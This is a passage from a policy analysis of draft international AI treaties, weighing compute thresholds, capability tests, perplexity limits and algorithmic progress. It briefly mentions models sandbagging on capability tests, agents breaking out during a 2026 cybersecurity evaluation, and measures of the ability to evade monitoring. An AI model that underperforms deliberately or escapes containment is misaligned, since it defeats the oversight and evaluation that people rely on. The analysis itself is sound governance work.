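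The case for sharing is that, under the earlier version, other governments may never see evidence of a violation if the agency's staff overlook it or give in to political pressure. Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would insist on doing their own analysis. They cite the START I nuclear treaty, under which the United States and Russia shared almost all the data that sensors transmitted during missile tests.

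START I is a better precedent for an exchange between the two powers than for the draft's treatment of other countries. Under START I, each side gave up its own secrets and received the other's. Under the November 2025 version, the American and Chinese governments could obtain the Canadian company's code, but Canada would have no matching right to see American or Chinese code.

The November 2025 version also seems to contradict itself. Inspectors may not take data out of a training facility, and governments need the owner's permission to obtain models they did not train. But the rule against withholding information appears to entitle both governments to a copy of any checkpoint the technical body has received.

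Sharing a shorter record would resolve most of this conflict. Both governments' inspectors have already read the code by the time they approve a run, so officials at home mainly need to know the run's size, dates, location and methods, and any later changes. The code and data could stay at the facility. Scher and colleagues propose something similar as an early step towards their treaty. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially disclose the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most important AI systems, but not the parameters or algorithms. However, analysts at home could not check whether an inspector had missed something in the code.

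The chip register is also sensitive because it shows where AI hardware is, and the draft allows military action against that hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a state is less likely to cheat if others could quickly disable its chips. But a government that fears an attack may see the register as a list of targets. START I again offers a precedent, because it included a classified agreement to exchange the coordinates of strategic weapons.

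### What the drafts leave to annexes

Many of the practical rules do not exist yet. Miotti and Wasil leave the inspection procedure and the international agency to later negotiations, and Scholefield and colleagues would let the AI safety institutes set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Notes in the MIRI draft assign several matters to future annexes:

- how the technical body monitors a training run;
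- how inspectors certify the destruction of chips;
- exactly which products count as AI chips or chip-making equipment;
- which factories and production steps need monitoring, and by what methods;
- how members must support research on verification.

Scher and colleagues defend this approach by comparing it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. The comparison is reasonable for something like a destruction certificate, but less reassuring for the approval of training runs, where the missing details could change what the treaty allows.

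The draft does not say how early a report must arrive, how long inspectors may take, which methods the first Whitelist contains or what makes a capability "worrisome". If the list were broad and inspectors answered within a week, most developers could work normally up to 10²⁴ FLOP, but with a narrow list and slow inspectors, the ban would in practice start at 10²² FLOP.

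## How well training compute predicts danger

The drafts all assume that a model trained with more compute is likely to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide this assumption into three steps. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, a model with lower error tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to carry more risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

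Weaknesses compound along a chain like this. If each of the three steps had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and nothing else linked compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The real figures are unknown, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### From compute to prediction error

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve:

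loss ≈ E + k ÷ Cᵃ

Here C is training compute and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants k and a by training smaller models. If a were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would remove about 11 per cent of the error above E. This relationship between compute and error is the best-supported step in the argument. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, describes it as relatively smooth and consistent.

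However, the curve only holds for a given design and kind of data. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that developers can get the same performance from less compute by removing duplicates or poor examples from the training data.

The rate at which loss falls over time can change quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

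Larger training runs may explain part of the fall in loss and better methods the rest, but a chart of loss against release date doesn't show how much each contributed. If better methods contributed much, the same amount of compute now achieves a considerably lower loss than it did a year ago.

### From prediction error to capability

As training compute increases, capability improves less smoothly than loss does. According to Pistillo and colleagues, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's oversight threshold. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have expected the larger models to fail the test too.

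Some researchers think that such jumps come from how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores zero, the same as a model that gets none right, so steady progress can look sudden. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Heim and Koessler add that larger models did worse on some tasks, although on some of these the trend reversed with further scaling.

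Reinforcement learning has weakened this step much more. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of an early paper on scaling laws, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports the following figures from Kaplan's essay. The last column is an index of general capability.

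| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On these figures, o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index at the same loss, and o3 scores 22 points higher with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher. The index may somewhat overstate the gains from reinforcement learning, because both test questions and training tasks tend to have answers that a program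 can check. Even so, ranking these four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although it is third on the index.

Training compute is a slightly better measure than loss here, because a treaty can count the operations used for reinforcement learning, as the MIRI draft does. But counting them helps little if that stage uses little compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 per cent except in one small robotics model. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. An inspector could learn almost nothing about a gain of that size from a 1 per cent increase in a model's total. The MIRI draft's separate, lower limit on post-training older models deals with this problem more directly than a better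 count would.

Other measurements are consistent with Kaplan's figures. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Progress on METR's index of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, but the timing alone doesn't prove that these caused it.

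Epoch AI uses a regression on frontier models' capability scores and training compute to estimate how much of their improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. On its capability scale, frontier models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The two effects are hard to separate because compute and software have both improved over time, so there are few cases among frontier models in which one changed without the other. Treaty drafters would learn more from comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute in different years, or with different amounts in the same year.

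### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker collected two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. A growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored worse than the best model below that size. In one of Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

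The comparison exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. The standard formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the smaller model used about a fifth as much compute, rather than the twentieth that parameter counts alone would suggest. That difference is still large enough that, under the MIRI draft, inspectors could approve Llama 3 8B as a new model, while the weaker Falcon would be illegal.

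Distillation has since produced much smaller models with some strong abilities. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 per cent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on graduate-level science questions, scoring 49.9 per cent to the small model's 33.8 per cent. The small model had learnt how to solve mathematical problems without acquiring GPT-4o's breadth of knowledge.

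DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent in the same competition after reinforcement learning, but 72.6 per cent when it was trained on R1's answers instead. So the smaller model's strength came partly from the compute used to train R1.

This evidence is more worrying for misuse than for loss of control. Someone with a specific harmful purpose might need only a narrowly skilled model that fits on a laptop. The superintelligence that MIRI fears would need great breadth as well as skill, and small models have so far been weakest in breadth.

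### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer, for instance by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach".

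The paper reproduces results from ARC Prize, a contest built around visual puzzles, in which performance kept improving as the compute used for answers rose by a factor of 10,000. A thousand-token answer from a model like DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, so 10,000 times as much is about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A single H100 at full rated speed could do that in twelve minutes. That amount is less than a ten-thousandth of the MIRI draft's oversight threshold for training, and owners of sixteen H100s could legally use it without monitoring.

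There are limits to how far extra inference compute can make up for a small training run. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it well, because using compute effectively at that scale takes a lot of research. Longer reasoning alone also won't supply a fact the model lacks. And the developer has to pay for the extra compute with every answer, which matters to a company with millions of customers but much less to an attacker who needs one good answer.

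Adding inference to the threshold would also make a model's tier depend partly on how people use it, as the paper notes. The same model could be in a low tier on a student's computer and a high tier in a data centre, and it could change tiers when its owner bought more chips. Limiting the size of chip clusters is more practical because it restricts how much inference anyone can do in a given time, but this works only if the permitted clusters are small.

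### From capability to risk

Risk depends on much besides a model's capability. Heim and Koessler name three other factors:

- whether AI helps attackers or defenders more;
- how many people want to cause harm with it, and how able they are to do so;
- how well a society can withstand attacks and accidents.

A model that finds flaws in software may make a country safer or less safe, depending on how quickly the country's companies repair them. People also rely more heavily on a more capable model, so a failure can do more harm, but the model may fail less often. Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger.

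Hooker agrees that size increases some risks. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorise, and so leak, private information. But these harms appear far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold at that level misses most of them. The treaty drafts address catastrophes, which have very little historical record, so researchers can't regress them on training compute as they can with test scores.

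Biology is the clearest case in which training with little compute may carry serious risk. President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler reported an estimate that one model had reached it. They distinguish language models that specialise in biology from narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2. The narrow tools generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more.

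Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biology. Few studies have tested whether scaling laws hold for biological models, and a threshold low enough to catch narrow biological tools would apply to many laboratories. The MIRI draft would require approval for any model above 10²² FLOP, including biological ones. *A Narrow Path* imposes no compute-based duties below 10²⁵ FLOP. A government worried about engineered pathogens would probably do better to control dangerous data and the companies that make DNA to order, since a general compute limit low enough to help would also cover a lot of harmless research.

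### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses, as do Pistillo and colleagues. Both groups would use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models regulators and developers should examine more closely, not to settle how dangerous a model is. That examination, which could include capability tests and risk assessments, would then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

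Training compute is a practical basis for limits because it is easy to estimate and check, and because a threshold exempts developers who can't afford large training runs. Under Heim and Koessler's assumptions, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million.

Other laws use similar crude filters. When American environmental regulators assess a contaminated site, they first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and they investigate thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's compute threshold works similarly, and a developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

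Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have implemented them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed number, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A fixed threshold also gives developers a target to stay below. Hooker would replace it with a threshold that moves automatically to a set percentile of each year's models, and sort models by an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

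Heim and Koessler reply that this critique overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for further review. A filter can make many mistakes and still be useful if someone reviews the models it catches. This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, but it doesn't address dangerous small models, because those fall below the threshold and nobody reviews them.

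Later evidence has damaged both positions, though Hooker was right that improvements outside traditional training would matter more and more. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They expected later improvements to be incremental and unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with far more compute. The scores of o1 and o3 make that recommendation hard to defend. Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but it has been faster than they expected.

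Training compute is still useful for predicting danger, however. GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026, probably used nearly fifty times as much of it as GPT-4. The companies with the best models still build enormous data centres, which suggests that compute still matters. A thousandfold difference in training compute is a good indicator of which model is more dangerous, but a fivefold difference is a poor one. Wherever drafters set a threshold, some models will fall just above or below it, and it will misclassify some of those.

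Hooker also objected in 2024 that thresholds covered almost no existing models. Thresholds now have the opposite problem of covering too many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

### Why a ban needs more than a filter

The filter defence supports an oversight tier fairly well. A developer who crosses an oversight threshold files a report and submits to an examination, and if the model proves harmless, the review has wasted some time and money. A prohibition tier involves no examination, so the authority never learns whether the forbidden model would have been dangerous and can't correct a mistaken ban.

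Heim and Koessler propose that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. They would allow some precautions, such as stronger security, based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them once the model is shown to be safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar distinction. If a threshold only makes developers register their models, the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but rules that block deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt.

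Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that examining a model costs $1 million, that examinations catch half of all dangerous models, that banning a model forfeits $1 billion in benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An examination is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in 500,000. A ban is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds one in 1,000, so it requires evidence of a risk 500 times as large.

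Defenders of a ban could dispute each of these numbers. MIRI mainly worries about extinction, and anyone who shares that worry would put the cost of a catastrophe far above $1 trillion. If it were a thousand times that amount, a ban would be worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. An examination may also catch fewer than half of the dangerous models, or come too late if a model escapes during training. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* concedes that until governments can evaluate AI systems well, thresholds based on compute or cost "may be the only tenable proxy available".

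A ban can also work despite some errors that would undermine a filter. It needs every model below the line to be safe, but it doesn't have to rank models correctly, and its supporters accept that it will forbid many harmless models above the line. It would be embarrassing to ban Falcon 180B and allow Llama 3 8B, which is the better model, but it wouldn't be dangerous, because neither could cause a catastrophe. Evidence that small models can be made dangerous, through distillation, reinforcement learning or more computing at the time of use, is a much more serious objection, because it means that a ban could impose all its restrictions and still fail to prevent the harm.

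To address this, the MIRI draft sets a very low threshold and restricts research into better methods. This makes the ban more likely to work, but a larger share of what it forbids is harmless. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off for thresholds below the frontier, which provide a large margin of safety but are the most likely to burden harmless models.

### What experts thought in 2024

A survey by researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI found the same preference for filters. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

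| Statement about training compute thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody should use them alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A company that exceeds one should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers | 0.24 |
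| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The surveyed experts disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should depend on compute. They gave more support to thresholds based on capabilities (1.13) and to "red lines", meaning capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.01). They thought a developer should pause if its system crosses a red line (1.27).

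Experts who worked for companies were mildly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but their staff may know more about how easily a developer can get round a threshold. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked for companies, so this comparison relies on a few dozen people at most.

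The survey offers little support for a prohibition tier based on compute alone, but Schuett and colleagues didn't ask about a treaty. They also didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. About 70 per cent of the invitations went to members of an OECD expert network, many of whom work on policy. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, just as the survey was starting, so the experts answered before most of the evidence about reasoning models existed.

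### Capability tests and other measures

If compute is a crude measure of danger, a treaty might base its tiers on another measure. The main alternatives differ in what they leave out and in when an inspector can know the result.

| Measure | When it is known | Reflects reinforcement learning? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Only through the operations used | Ignores the quality of methods and data |
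| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with forecasts beforehand | No | Companies measure it differently |
| Effective compute | After training | Depends on the chosen test | No agreed way to calculate it |
| Capability tests | During and after training | Yes | Cannot prove that an ability is absent |
| Risk estimates | Mostly after training | Yes | Little historical data |

Of the measures inspectors could apply today, capability tests come closest to measuring the danger a treaty is meant to limit. But Heim and Koessler doubt that these tests can replace compute as a first filter. The tests are unreliable and easy to game, because a developer can choose favourable ones or train a model to do badly on them. A model might even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts strongly agreed that the limitations of current tests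 make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21).

Testing also comes late, when somebody could already have stolen the model. The test itself can be dangerous, as it was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation. Drafters can reduce this problem by using a compute threshold to decide which training runs need permission, and then having inspectors test the model at checkpoints during training. The MIRI draft allows for this, but only for training runs below the compute level at which its ban starts.

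Effective compute adjusts a model's training compute for more efficient training methods. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year, the run counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would correct one of the main faults of a plain FLOP count, which ignores such gains in efficiency. But researchers disagree about which performance measure to base the adjustment on, and nobody can reliably calculate effective compute before training. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators against using it for now.

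### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI put forward another measure, perplexity, in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI models owe their intelligence mainly to learning to predict a very large body of data, and he therefore proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss.

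Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects models to gain new transformative abilities when their loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. Under the proposal, companies would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as, perhaps, a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

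Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities improve.

OpenAI might want a limit soon because the published losses are improving much faster than they used to. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI eight years at the average rate of improvement before 2026, but would take little more than one year at the rate since February 2026.

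A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it accounts for more efficient pretraining. If a developer finds a way to reach a lower loss with the same compute, the model reaches the perplexity limit sooner. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Mowshowitz also thinks it is a good candidate for one of several measures. An inspector could measure loss repeatedly during pretraining and stop the run at the limit.

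Companies would first have to agree on how to measure a model's loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1.8 on the same word, the one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, and the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6. Measuring loss per character would fix this. The treaty body would also need a secret set of test text, because a developer who knew the text could prepare for it.

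Kaplan, replying to Pachocki, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to oaoage, the first is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The second is that a developer can change its measured loss by altering the training mix or the evaluation format. For example, a company close to the limit could leave some kinds of text until after pretraining, and its official loss would then make the finished model look less capable than it is.

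The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Compute thresholds can have a similar effect. If a treaty counts only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning. If it counts all training, they will have more reason to spend compute when people use the model. A treaty therefore needs some control over whatever its main measure leaves out. This is an argument for combining limits on training, chips and research, as the MIRI draft does, despite the downsides.

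Kaplan would use several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has already begun to publish some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures could reveal signs of self-improving AI that might not show up in a training compute total. But two of the three describe a company's operations as a whole, and an inspector couldn't use any of them to decide whether a particular training run should start. Training compute is still the most practical measure for that decision.

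## Changing the tiers as algorithms improve

Training methods keep improving, so models trained under a fixed compute threshold can be more capable each year. The faster algorithms improve, the faster states would have to lower the threshold.

### How researchers measure the rate

One way to measure the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability starts from a fixed test score. The researcher finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a line through them. The slope gives the rate. Another method fits an equation to models of many different abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this one:

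capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. To get the same yearly gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute. This sixfold yearly rate depends heavily on k, which the researchers estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

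Treaty drafters have mostly relied on an older, lower estimate. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

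Several later estimates are much higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median across score levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, gave a best guess of 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Ho has also raised an earlier estimate, and guesses tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50.

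### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests.

Scher also measures something different, which is how fast other developers catch up once one has reached a capability. Followers know that the goal is possible, and they can train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. Estimates of this kind leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Under Aguirre's counting rule, which includes the teacher's training, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly.

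The data are also poor. Scher's rates for individual score levels run from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on the study objected that it measured progress from inefficient models such as Grok 3, which exaggerated later gains. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests. Their forecasts for the following year were similar, though, with Scher expecting a twentyfold fall and the commenter about a thirteenfold one.

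Another reason for doubt, which bears directly on treaties, is that some inventions improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that modern transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data. Progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may have come from developers getting more out of these two changes as they used more compute.

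A cap on training compute would stop those budgets from growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that without the growth in compute, the apparent gains would have been much smaller. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Rates measured while compute is growing may therefore overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a treaty.

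This finding is encouraging for treaty drafters, but the experiments behind it stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the scale in question. Better data could also keep making training more efficient under a cap, especially if developers can still use the strongest existing models to train new ones. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data was the cause.

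The relevant rate of algorithmic progress depends on the harm. If today's best models can already help someone build a weapon, the catch-up rate shows how soon a small developer could train an equivalent. Developers have no superintelligent model to copy, so for superintelligence the rate of progress at the frontier is a better guide, and most estimates of it are lower than the catch-up rate.

### The price of using a model

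The price of using AI, which is a different quantity, has also fallen quickly. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given test score had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In an example from Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

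Cheaper chips and competition between companies lower this price even if training methods don't improve. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that it fell five- to tenfold a year. When they looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the decline was about threefold a year.

The measured fall in prices also depends on the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens.

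Training compute and the price of use can even move in opposite directions. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were longer. The 13-fold figure therefore shouldn't be used to decide how fast to lower a training threshold. It is more useful for estimating how many people can afford to use a dangerous model once one exists.

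### How fast the tiers sink

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level of the ban in the MIRI draft. It will take 10²² FLOP, the draft's oversight threshold, once methods have become a hundred times as efficient:

years = ln 100 ÷ ln(yearly fall)

This takes 4.2 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 18 months if they improve twentyfold a year. The last column of the table gives the time until sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a declared facility, could train the same model in 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

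| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough | Years until sixteen H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6.3 × 10²³ | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²² | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.1 | 0.7 |

After 4.2 years at the older rate, a developer could match the capability of a model trained at today's ban threshold without having to report the training. To keep that capability banned, states would have to lower the ban threshold to 10²² FLOP. If they kept the oversight threshold a hundred times lower, it would drop to 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could exceed in three days.

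*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan also set the ban a hundredfold above the oversight threshold, so the same times apply to them. Miotti and Wasil left a thousandfold gap, which would last 6.3 years if algorithms improved threefold a year and 2.3 years if they improved twentyfold.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued for 4.2 years, and rental prices followed, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together would cut the cost of training a model from $1 million today to about $2,000.

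The MIRI draft would not necessarily fail after 4.2 years, because its ban starts below the level at which MIRI expects danger, by an unknown margin. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training it would become legal with approval after 4.2 years. After 8.4 years, anyone could train it unsupervised. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, these times would shrink to two and four years.

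### Rules for lowering and raising the thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* acknowledges that dangerous systems will take less compute over time. The treaty's members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and an international agency would be responsible for adjusting them. The treaty does not specify how the members would vote or what would happen if they disagreed with the agency.

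If algorithms improve threefold a year, meeting yearly to revise the thresholds may be enough, provided that members leave a margin for the next twelve months. At twentyfold a year, a threshold would lose most of its value between meetings. The Novichok amendment to the chemical schedules took 600 days. In that time, algorithms would improve sixfold at the slower rate and more than a hundredfold at the faster rate.

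The MIRI draft's emergency procedure allows the Director-General to immediately change the training thresholds, the size limit for chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each member has a veto, so either the United States or China could restore the old rule by withholding consent.

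This matters less for large runs, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP, so the country that wanted the lower limit could refuse approval. The oversight threshold is more vulnerable. If the Director-General cut it to 10²¹ FLOP and one member let the cut lapse, runs between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would again need no approval, so inspectors could not block them. A safer rule would keep an emergency cut in force until the Council agreed to lift it. That would give one official great power over an industry, although the Council can recall the Director-General.

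Under Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human, an international agency would agree on limits with the member states, which would then make them law. The agency could lower the compute cap if better algorithms made this necessary, but could raise it only if this were safe "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". The plan sets no timetable or voting rule, so a single reluctant government might hold up a cut.

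Another design would raise the thresholds slightly every day on a published timetable, and a neutral board of experts could vote to cut them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient. Companies could plan for the daily rise, and it would avoid a sudden jump in capability when a pause ended. But the thresholds would rise automatically, while cutting them would depend on somebody noticing a discovery that a company might keep secret. If training efficiency tripled every year, the thresholds would have to fall by 0.3 per cent a day just to hold capability steady. A cautious treaty would do better with a timetable that lowered the thresholds by default and required a vote to stop the decline.

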